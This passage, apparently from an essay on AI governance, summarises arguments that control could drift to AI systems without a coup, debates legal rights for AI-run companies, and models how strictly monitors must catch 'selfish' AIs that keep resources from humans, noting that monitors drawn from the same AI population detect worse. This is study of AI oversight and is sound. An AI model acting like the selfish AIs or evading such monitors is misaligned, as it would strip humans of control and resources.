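Control could also pass to AIs without a coup. Mohseni reports that Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue that states and economies have served human interests partly because they needed human work and thought, and that automation removes this need. Each step in the transfer could be lawful and popular. A bank might let an AI approve payments because it made fewer mistakes than the staff, then close the department that knew how to do the work.

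Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue in *The Rights Monster* that almost any legal rights for AI, including companies run only by machines, would lead towards such a loss of control. They want humans to keep legal control of AI systems, and each system to be registered and make decisions that a court can read. Their concern is reasonable if AI-run companies can accumulate money and hire one another without limit. It is less persuasive against Delaware's draft, which does not let one AIC be the member of another and requires a way to terminate the agent. But a legislature could remove those limits later, especially if AI-run companies had become an important source of state revenue.

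In response to the argument from institutions, Mohseni argues that a law can protect a weaker party by deterring the stronger one with penalties, but somebody has to impose them. If AIs enforce the law, the weaker party's protection still depends on the AIs' own aims.

The model can be used to calculate how strict enforcement must be when AIs that keep more resources also spread faster. Suppose a well-behaved AI leaves 25% of its resources to humans and a selfish one leaves nothing. If monitors catch half of the selfish AIs and take 40% of the resources of each one caught, selfish AIs lose 20% on average. This is less than the 25% that well-behaved AIs give up, so the selfish ones spread. If monitors catch 70%, the average loss rises to 28% and the selfish AIs die out. When monitors come from the same population as the AIs they watch, detection gets worse as selfish AIs become more common,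 so Mohseni recommends choosing monitors from outside that population.
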